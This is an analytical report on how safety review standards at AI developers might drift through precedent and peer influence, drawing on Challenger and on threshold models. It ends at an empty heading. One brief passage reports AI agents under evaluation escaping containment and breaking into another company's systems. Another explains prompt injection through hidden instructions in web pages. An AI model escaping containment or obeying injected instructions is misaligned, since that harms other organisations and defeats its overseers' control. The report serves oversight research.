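# Peer effects and drift in safety review standards at AI developers

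## How AI developers review safety, and what it means for a standard to drift

In a safety review, an AI developer's own staff judge whether the company may train a model further, use it internally or release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, all have such a process and have published rules for it. Outside assessors play some part, but *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports that much of the testing stays inside the companies. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough therefore work alongside one another and the people who built it.

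That closeness is why we should ask about peer effects. A peer effect is a change in one reviewer's judgement caused by the judgements or conduct of colleagues. If one reviewer starts to approve models that she would once have sent back, others may follow her, and the company's standard may fall without anybody having decided to lower it. We largely don't know whether this happens at AI developers, because almost nobody has measured it there. The evidence comes from other professions and from the companies' public record, and it matters a good deal which of the two a claim is based on. The only evidence on review procedure is the public record, which consists mostly of what the developers say about themselves.

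### The rules that reviewers apply

Reviewers work from a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a framework, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards when a model reaches them.

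OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It is Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development.

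The other two companies apply the same idea differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "Critical Capability Levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less than severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, has a table of thresholds, including the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only a basic technical education. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what the whole industry should do. The industry column says that a developer should provide a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow, but Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations in that column unilaterally.

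### One model's path

Astra, the OpenAI model that became GPT-6 Astra, went through this process in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI disclosed more of the steps than usual. Internal evaluations showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. For cybersecurity, that level means, roughly, that a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI called the finding preliminary. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment. On 1 September, after more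 evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The exchanges between staff in those weeks are not public, but the written procedure is. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI writes up its findings in capability reports and safeguards reports, which go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders from several functions. The group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The company's leadership then makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

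Peer effects depend partly on who contributes to the assessment, and the record on this is patchy. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Safety* describes a review that involves research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff, so people with a launch to deliver have a say in it. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the Advisory Group's leadership rotates in one-year terms, with Sandhini Agarwal as chair, though this may be out of date. Rotation would matter because a newcomer has had less time to absorb the group's habits. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, and an outsider cannot determine which account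 is correct.

OpenAI also reviews models before they reach release. Its blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described three stages: research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The post also says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is looser than the 2025 text, though a blog post's summary is weak evidence that the rule changed. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), OpenAI by then also required an approved safety case for research jobs in which models act as agents. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear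 power as a goal the company is still working towards.

The public result of a safety review is usually a system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a "safety overview" that covers the model's cyber capabilities, the safeguards against misuse and the remaining difficulty of monitoring its reasoning. Such documents show the evidence and the outcome, but much less of how the developer weighed that evidence. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI described its evaluations as "one part" of its decision-making.

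At Anthropic, different people would have reviewed the same model. Subject-matter experts draft a Risk Report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. Anthropic then informs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Those two need to approve the report only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model, but Anthropic separately analyses any public release that is significantly more capable than anything it has already analysed. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final report, a larger internal audience than the other two companies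 promise in their frameworks.

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" before a new frontier model's first external deployment to assess how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level. If the model has reached one, staff must add a safety case. Then "the appropriate governance function" determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind does not say who serves in that function. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, fairly calls the governance section thin, since it is a single paragraph and names no office.

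### Where judgement enters

The frameworks leave room for a standard to slip because they do not fully specify how a model will be judged, and the companies admit this. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

Borderline test results most clearly leave room for reviewers to differ. Astra was found to be possibly Critical in early August and definitely Critical by 1 September. OpenAI chose to tighten security after the first finding. A different group of reviewers, or the same group a year later, could have waited for the second without breaking any rule about what Critical means. Reviewers also have to interpret the tests themselves. In a November 2026 paper that Kumari describes, Anthropic argued that single-prompt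 tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A good score can therefore reassure one reviewer but not another.

Reviewers must also decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's test is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind's is whether they bring it to "an acceptable level", but neither phrase contains a number. Google DeepMind lists considerations that may inform the judgement, including what rival models can do and how well their makers protect them. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a further release adds less risk. This reasoning has merit, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards can lead another company to review its models less strictly, even if neither changes its published rules.

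Reviewers also have to interpret the rules. For a model at the Critical cyber level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August the company paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, while Astra work that met them could continue. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Whether a partial pause satisfies the rule depends on whether the rule already applied to a model that was only possibly Critical and whether OpenAI had by then specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI's own staff answer both questions. Its reviewers must also reconcile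 this framework with the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has separate risk tiers, including tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", approves development and deployment decisions, and proposes changes to the policy. These calls can be difficult. For example, one of the two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to run at double its expected rate, provided it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Two honest reviewers could disagree, from the same data, about whether that condition is met.

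### The standard as a number

A reviewer's standard is the level of apparent risk above which she refuses approval. Signal detection theory makes this definition exact. Psychologists use the theory to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes.

Suppose a panel forms an impression of each model's risk, a single number *x* that combines the test results, the safeguards and the panel's unease. Unsafe models tend to produce a higher *x* than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, *x* is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −d′/2 for safe models and +d′/2 for unsafe ones. The distance between the means, d′, is the panel's sensitivity, or its skill at telling the two groups apart. The panel blocks any model whose *x* exceeds a cut-off *c*, called the criterion.

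Let H be the share of unsafe models that the panel blocks and F the share of safe models that it blocks. Write z for the function that turns a share into the matching position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The set-up then gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding the two, yields

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

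c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A hypothetical panel blocks 90% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. Its sensitivity is 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1, and its criterion, *c*, is −½(1.28 − 0.84), or about −0.22, which is negative because the panel leans towards blocking. Some years later, the same panel blocks 70% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. Its sensitivity is almost unchanged at 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2, but its criterion has risen to about 0.56. The panel can still tell safe models from unsafe ones about as well as before, but it now requires much more apparent risk before it blocks a model. Its standard, in the ordinary sense, has dropped even though *c* has risen.

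A manager who scored the panel on its share of correct decisions would miss the drop and think the panel had improved. If 10 models in every 100 are unsafe, the earlier panel decides 81 cases correctly and the later one between 92 and 93, because most models are safe and the later panel rarely blocks a safe one. But the number of unsafe models that get through rises from one to three.

### What resembles drift

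Drift is a change in the standard without better evidence or an openly changed rule to explain it. The standard can become stricter or looser, though the worry is about loosening. A falling share of blocked models is the usual symptom, but it is poor evidence of drift because the share also falls when the models or the tests improve. The invented figures below all start from the same panel.

| Situation | Unsafe models per 100 | H | F | d′ | c | Blocked per 100 | Unsafe models approved |
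|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.22 | 27 | 1 |
| Lower standard | 10 | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.56 | 11.5 | 3 |
| Safer models | 2 | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.22 | 21.4 | 0.2 |
| Better evidence | 10 | 96% | 10% | 3.0 | −0.22 | 18.6 | 0.4 |

If models become safer, the panel blocks less often because fewer models warrant it. If the evidence improves, perhaps through better tests, the panel makes fewer mistakes of both kinds and d′ rises. The criterion stays the same in both cases.

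A sensible panel may move its criterion on purpose, because the best cut-off depends on how common unsafe models are and on how bad it is to approve one compared with blocking a safe one. In the worked example, the move from −0.22 to 0.56 would be right if the odds of a model being unsafe had fallen to less than a fifth of what they were. A panel with good evidence of such a fall has not drifted, but one that is only more bothered by delayed launches than it used to be has. The figures would be identical in both cases.

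An open rule change also looks the same as drift in the figures, and only written records distinguish the two. All three companies have such records. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, which has gone through nine versions since September 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* gives dates for four versions of its framework. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as part of a wider tightening, as Free Press Journal reported, so the 2025 text may not match what its reviewers apply now. An open change may still be a bad one, but it is a different problem from drift because critics can read the new rule and object to it.

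Some changes fall in between. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that warn when a model may be approaching a Critical Capability Level. If a model reaches a threshold but staff judge that it is still far from the level and that the risk is acceptable, they may move the threshold. The published framework allows this but doesn't commit the company to publishing each change. One such change is probably good calibration, but a long run of them in the same direction, each made by people who remember the last, would be hard to tell from drift.

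Nobody can measure H and F for a real developer. When a model is blocked, nobody can observe whether it would have been harmless in use. An unsafe model that is released may do no visible damage for years, and a company reviews too few models for the shares to mean much. The definition is still useful because it specifies what would have to change for a claim of drift to be true.

There are several competing explanations for why a review standard might shift. In what the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance, people come to see a breach of a safety norm as normal after repeating it without disaster. In threshold models, each reviewer relaxes once a certain number or share of colleagues have done so, which means a few early movers can lead a whole group to relax. In an information cascade, reviewers reasonably follow earlier approvals and ignore their own evidence,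 so an early mistake can carry over into later reviews. Commercial pressure, such as a deadline or a rival's launch, is a shared cause that affects every reviewer at once, and the result can look like a peer effect even if no reviewer has influenced another. If the explanation is open revision, much of the apparent slippage is companies rewriting their rules in public, with no hidden change in how reviewers judge.

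## The view that standards slip through accepted exceptions

People who hold this view think that a safety standard can fall a long way without anyone choosing to lower it. Reviewers see a result that should not occur under their rules. They study it, conclude that the system can tolerate it, and approve. Nothing bad happens. When a slightly worse result appears, they compare it with the one they already accepted rather than with the original rule. This may happen even when everyone involved is competent, honest and careful about procedure.

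Vaughan (2015) developed this view in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, by studying NASA's decisions before the Challenger accident. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In each round of decisions, a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next round started from whatever risk officials had accepted in the last one.

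### The O-ring record

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments. A primary rubber O-ring and a secondary one as backup sealed each joint, and putty was supposed to shield them from the burning gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original tolerance for damage was zero.

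NASA had warnings about the joint before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly where Thiokol had predicted it would close, and a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. NASA fitted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the design. In December 1982, it stopped classing the secondary ring as a dependable backup. Its rules required the joint to have a backup, so NASA waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

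The table below gives the main findings from the flights and NASA's reasons for continuing to fly. Field joints connected the booster's segments, and nozzle joints held the exhaust nozzle.

| Flight | What engineers found | How NASA treated it before the next flights |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | A primary ring in a field joint had lost 0.053 inches | The review for the next flight did not discuss it |
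| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings, one in a field joint | Acceptable: calculated maximum 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Acceptable: short exposure and a backup ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring had lost 0.032 | A formal launch constraint, which the project manager then waived flight by flight |
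| 61-A, October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint, gas past the primary ring in two field joints | The top-level review for the next flight did not mention it |

For the 1984 decision, which set the pattern, NASA had a calculation and a laboratory test whose results left a margin of about 5%. A year later, after flight 51-C, Thiokol prepared a detailed analysis that included the effect of cold. An 18-page briefing had shrunk to a one-page chart by the time it reached NASA's top-level review. The chart left out temperature and cited the 1984 review in support, so the earlier acceptance became part of the evidence for the next one.

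Flight 51-B should have broken the pattern, because a ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum calculated in 1984 and well over twice a newer estimate of 0.070. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, told the Presidential Commission that the calculation assumed the ring sealed, and that a leak check at higher pressure would now ensure that it did. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. Five days before that flight, an entry in the tracking system marked the problem as closed, which he later called an error.

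In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". That is right about what NASA accepted. Joint damage became more frequent and took new forms, and NASA found a reason to accept each of them. However, no later flight produced deeper erosion in a field joint, the kind that failed on Challenger, than the second flight had in 1981.

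### Why each step looked reasonable

Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA, describes three ways the warnings lost their force. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. For example, Flight 41-D, launched in August 1984, came back with eroded rings, but the next two flights came back clean. Other signals were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Flight 51-C, for instance, had followed what Thiokol described as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Finally, the signals became routine. Eight of the nine flights in 1985 showed some heat or gas damage to the seals, and by then damage looked like normal operation.

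NASA always stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but its standard slipped on ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. In AI safety reviews, the corresponding cases would be borderline test results and safeguards of uncertain strength, where the published frameworks leave most to judgement.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, took a harsher view than Vaughan. He called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards because it had got away with it the last time. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan rejects that phrase and says that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. The two disagree about what the engineers and managers believed, but they largely agree about the part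 that safe flights played in the reasoning.

The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before Challenger's last flight were poor evidence that it was safe. The OECD gives the programme's final record as two shuttles lost in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70%. Even if the true risk had been 1 in 20, the chance would have been 29%. NASA could use the record to rule out a very dangerous shuttle, but not to distinguish a risk it might have accepted from one several times larger.

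This was partly drift, in the sense of a change in the standard that better evidence does not explain. A test supported the 1984 move from no tolerance to some tolerance, though only weakly. The 1985 decisions are much harder to defend on the evidence, because NASA kept flying even though the new evidence was more worrying than the old.

### How small steps add up

Three other writers on accidents add to Vaughan's account. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in a 1997 paper on risk management that managers push for lower cost and workers look for less effort, so everyday practice moves towards the boundary of safe operation, which people often cannot see until they cross it. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook studied how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. He used the term "practical drift" for the slow separation of local practice from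 written procedure, in which each unit sensibly adapts the rules to its own work while assuming that the other units still follow them. At an AI developer, testers might shorten an evaluation because they trust the monitoring team to catch problems, while the monitoring team relaxes because it trusts the evaluation. In *Drift into Failure* (2011), Sidney Dekker argued that organisations under competitive pressure move in small steps, each of which makes the next easier to justify.

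Simple arithmetic shows what small steps can do. Suppose that reviewers will approve a model if its apparent risk is no more than 5% above the highest risk they have accepted so far, and that each new model uses up the whole allowance. If the first accepted risk is r₀, the accepted risk after n further approvals is

rₙ = r₀ × 1.05ⁿ

If each approval accepts 5% more risk than the last, the accepted risk is 28% above its starting level after five approvals, 1.98 times that level after 14, and more than four times after 30. At one approval a quarter, it nearly doubles in three and a half years. No reviewer faces a large increase, and if a panel's estimates of risk vary by 10% from one reading to the next, its members could not detect a 5% increase.

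The accepted risk keeps growing in this calculation only because the baseline moves. If the same reviewers allowed the same 5% but always measured it from r₀, the accepted risk could never exceed 1.05 × r₀, however many models they approved. The calculation also assumes that reviewers loosen the standard more readily than they tighten it. If they tightened it by a similar amount about as often, it would fluctuate without a trend. In Vaughan's account, the imbalance arises because a safe outcome leaves the new tolerance in place, and the disaster that would reverse it is rare. NASA's steps were uneven and some were large, so the calculation is best read as an illustration of how slippage can escape notice.

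### What colleagues contribute

On this view, colleagues influence one another through shared precedent. Vaughan describes newcomers who adopt an established practice without questioning it, and others who object at first, learn the reasoning, hear that "this is the way we do it here", and go along. A new reviewer reads the file on the last case and starts from there, so her standards can slip without her watching a colleague relax theirs or counting how many others have. This is still a peer effect, because other people's judgements have changed hers, but the precedent can outlast everyone who set it. A reviewer working alone could slip in the same way if she measured each case against her own last approval.

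Changing personnel may help less than one would hope. The leadership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reportedly serves one-year terms, which would bring in someone with a new perspective, but that person would also inherit the group's past decisions. NASA's history supports this doubt. After Challenger, it transferred or retired the managers responsible, changed its procedures and set up a new safety office. But in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia because of a piece of insulating foam. Foam had come loose on flights for years, and engineers had judged it tolerable.

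Extra layers of review do not necessarily add independent judgement. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers, was adversarial by design and was open to all. But its upper tiers relied on the project groups for information and analysis, so they mostly approved what reached them. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's division of labour hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even when nobody conceals anything. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final launch decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings.

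### The application to AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, is the first sustained application of this literature to frontier AI. They draw four mechanisms from the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four now operate at AI developers at once.

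Barkett and colleagues start with production pressure, which comes from competition among a handful of companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. This pressure mainly shifts the burden of proof. Supporters of a launch once had to show that it was safe, but before the Challenger disaster, engineers who urged caution had to show that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues believe the same reversal has happened at AI companies, but they support this with general writing on AI races and cite no particular review in which it occurred.

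Their second mechanism, false assurance from success, most resembles the O-ring story. A model passes its tests, the company releases it, and no catastrophe follows. The company takes this as confirmation of both the model and the tests, and uses it as the baseline for the next, more capable model. They point to OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment failed, but not that anyone's standard had moved, because a standard that had been too low from the start would have produced the same failure.

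Proponents argue that structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and leadership work with different information and incentives, so a worrying finding may be on file without affecting a release. Their best evidence comes from the safety researchers who left these companies and said publicly that products had come before safety. This testimony is first-hand, and some of it describes eroding standards, but it comes from people who were unhappy enough to leave.

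The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Developers write, apply and enforce their own frameworks, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing employees certifying the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. "Erosion" is an odd word for this, since outside oversight of AI developers was never strong. Barkett and colleagues partly recognise this when they call the rules for AI embryonic. They argue that a young industry has no mature standard to depart from, and that whatever companies do becomes the standard. If so, deviance is hard to identify unless a company has written its own rules, as the leading developers now have.

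One of their remedies would directly stop accepted exceptions from lowering standards. They want companies to treat earlier safe releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to require new evidence of safety for each more capable generation of models.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had used Vaughan's term for a narrower problem in December 2025. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, is about companies that build products on language models and trust the output too much. An attacker can hijack such a model through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Rehberger holds that developers should therefore treat a model's output as untrusted and put security checks between it and any action. Instead, he writes, companies let agents act on it, find that this usually goes well, and gradually drop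 human oversight. Some sell agents while warning customers that those agents might compromise their computers. In a short post of the same title recommending the essay, Willison (2025) worries that nobody will care until an attack causes real economic harm that makes headlines.

A record without failures is weaker evidence of safety in Rehberger's case than it was for Challenger, which strengthens his point. Each safe flight gave a little information about whether an O-ring would fail on the next, but attackers choose when to act, so a year without a serious attack may only mean that nobody capable has tried. However, his evidence shows companies tolerating product designs that he and other specialists consider unacceptably insecure, and it provides little evidence about whether safety reviewers have become more lenient.

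### Is the evidence good enough?

Researchers chose the famous cases knowing that they had all ended in disaster. If nine in ten organisations routinely accept exceptions to their safety rules, then about nine in ten disasters will follow accepted exceptions, even if the exceptions do no harm. Measuring the danger would require knowing how often organisations accept exceptions without a disaster, and how often they refuse them.

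Barkett and colleagues answer, fairly, that they picked their cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a 2023 review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found the same dynamics in every sector. The review makes it hard to dismiss Challenger as peculiar to NASA, but studies that set out to examine normalization cannot show how common it is. Some organisations also seem to have resisted normalization. The OECD's example is SUBSAFE, the programme the US Navy created to ensure the integrity of submarine hulls after it lost the USS Thresher.

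Hindsight is a second problem, because anyone who knows that Challenger was lost will read the O-ring memos as a series of alarms. In much of her work, Vaughan tries to recover how these signals looked at the time, when every mission had anomalies in many parts of the shuttle. Hindsight can also distort judgments of NASA's later reforms, since the loss of Columbia makes the failed reforms easier to notice than any accidents the others prevented.

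Not all the warnings depended on hindsight, though. Data linking cold to damage existed, although Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says that the engineers who feared the cold lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers. On the night before the launch, the managers compared only the flights that had shown damage and saw no link with temperature. The Commission later added the undamaged flights, as somebody could have done before the launch, and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above and on all 4 at 63 or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

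Barkett and colleagues measured nothing inside an AI developer, which is the most serious weakness for this report's purposes. They acknowledge that their argument is an analogy. They also concede that departures of safety staff and repeated rewriting of company policies fit honest learning under difficult conditions as well as they fit normalization. Engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, they add, while an AI model's faults are diffuse and hard to tell from its normal behaviour. They think this difference, if anything, "heightens the concern", because people cannot correct what they cannot see. But it also makes their claim harder to establish, and a theory is difficult to refute if both visible warnings and their absence count as support for it.

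They also concede that AI developers know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and that some of them publicise the dangers themselves. They reply that awareness does not help while the structure stays the same, but admit that this is "easier to assert than to verify". The Columbia accident gives their reply some support. NASA knew about Challenger as well as any organisation could, yet many of its staff still believed the two accidents had nothing in common, even while investigators were publicly drawing the parallels.

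Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell normalization from learning. If a company is learning, its policy revisions should follow new safety information, whereas if it is normalizing, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and become more permissive over time. Researchers could apply this test to published documents now, but the results will often be hard to interpret, because a rival's release of a much stronger model is both a competitive event and news about what such models can do. A revision in the same month would fit either explanation.

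## The view that reviewers relax once enough colleagues have

In a threshold model, a reviewer responds to what her colleagues are doing now rather than to precedent, and she relaxes her standards because enough of them have relaxed theirs. She may still think the old standard was right, but holding out gets harder as others give way because fewer reviewers are left to help her defend delaying a launch. The number of colleagues who must give way before she does will vary from person to person.

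Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, developed this idea using riots as his main example. The larger a riot, the less likely the police are to arrest any one rioter, so someone who would never start a riot may join a large one. In his model, people act once enough others have acted for the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. A reviewer's personal threshold is the number or share of colleagues who must relax before she does. It depends on her view of the risk and on her ambition, temperament and job security, so two reviewers can have the same threshold for different reasons. Thresholds can also change. If a company dismissed a safety researcher, for example, dissent might look riskier and several reviewers' thresholds might fall at once.

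### Two nearly identical teams

Let r(t) be the share of reviewers who have relaxed after t rounds, and let F(r) be the share whose personal threshold is at most r. In each round, everyone whose personal threshold is no higher than the current share relaxes, so

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

The process settles where F(r) = r, because at that point the relaxed reviewers are too few to win over anybody new.

Suppose ten reviewers have personal thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 relaxed colleagues. The reviewer at 0 relaxes even if no colleague has. That is enough for the reviewer at 1, the two of them are enough for the reviewer at 2, and after ten rounds the whole team has relaxed. If the reviewer at 1 is replaced with another at 2, the reviewer at 0 still relaxes, but nobody else does, because they all need at least two relaxed colleagues.

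The average personal threshold is 4.5 in the original team and 4.6 in the altered one. An ordinary survey of attitudes would not distinguish the teams, yet one has abandoned its standard and the other has a single lenient member. Granovetter used 100 people instead of ten, and imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". If every reviewer at a company has become lenient, we can't conclude that most of them wanted to, and if nearly all have stayed strict, we can't conclude that they are firmly committed.

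### Stable standards and tipping points

The curve of F(r) may meet the diagonal F(r) = r at several points. A crossing is stable if the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it. If a few extra reviewers relax there, they are too few to keep one another relaxed, and they drift back if they are free to do so. A crossing from below to above is a tipping point, where a few extra relaxed reviewers lead more to relax, and so on until the team reaches the next stable crossing.

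In a large hypothetical organisation, reviewers' personal thresholds for relaxing follow a bell curve with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and reviewers can change back. The share of relaxed reviewers can settle either below 1% or near 100%, with a tipping point a little above 14%. If a deadline leads 10% of reviewers to relax, the share falls to about 7%, then 3%, then 2%. If it leads 20% to relax, the share rises to 31%, then 72%, then almost 100%, and stays there after the deadline has passed. A common cause, such as a deadline, can therefore start a change that peer effects sustain.

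Granovetter found that the spread of personal thresholds can matter as much as their average. He kept the mean at 25 in a group of 100 and increased the standard deviation. The final number of participants rose slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, because the low stable crossing had merged with the tipping point and disappeared.

### Who watches whom

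In the simplest version of the model, everybody sees everybody else and gives them equal weight. Granovetter relaxed this by letting friends count double. In a crowd of 100 with 48 rioters, a man who knows 20 people, 15 of them rioting, in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120. That is 52.5%, so he joins if his threshold is 50%, although fewer than half the crowd are rioting.

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each person a limited set of others to watch and defined the personal threshold as a share of that set. A reviewer with a threshold of 25% will relax after one colleague does if she watches four people or fewer, but only after three do if she watches ten. A lapse spreads widely only if it reaches reviewers who will relax after a single colleague does, and if enough of those reviewers are connected to one another.

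The more colleagues a reviewer watches, therefore, the more of them must relax before the reviewer does. But Watts found that in well-connected networks, nearly every small disturbance can die out before one that looked no different from the others spreads to almost everyone. In 1,000 simulated trials near the point where large cascades become impossible, this happened once. A company in that position could see many lapses fail to spread and wrongly conclude that its standard was secure. Watts simulated networks of 1,000 to 10,000 people, each connected to only a few others, so his result applies more naturally to a large company's technical staff than to a committee whose members all see one another.

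Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, studied behaviour that people take up only after seeing it in two or more others. Hearing about a lenient approval five times from one colleague counts as one source. They suggest several reasons why people might need more than one source, of which credibility and legitimacy seem the most relevant to reviewers. They cite an older study in which doctors hesitated to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them.

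This need for several sources changes how a practice spreads between groups. Centola and Macy modelled people arranged in a ring, each connected to the two nearest on either side. One extra connection across the ring is enough to carry a disease to the far side. A practice that requires two sources needs three such connections to start spreading there, and in general a practice that requires *a* sources needs a(a + 1)/2. By this reasoning, lenient habits could spread through a close-knit evaluation team without reaching a neighbouring team if only one person works with both. A reorganisation that moved several people together would be more likely to spread those habits.

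That protection may be weaker in practice. Centola and Macy's main analysis assumes that people never act before reaching their threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) drops that assumption and finds that distant connections speed up the spread after all. Reviewers are surely inconsistent enough for this to matter, so a company shouldn't rely on the distance between its teams to contain a lapse.

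It also matters whether reviewers respond to the number of relaxed colleagues or to their share of the panel. Suppose a reviewer on a panel of ten would relax once two others had, and the company then adds ten strict reviewers. If she responds to the number, two are still enough. If she responds to the share, it now takes four, so the strict newcomers help restrain her.

### Reviewers who hide what they think

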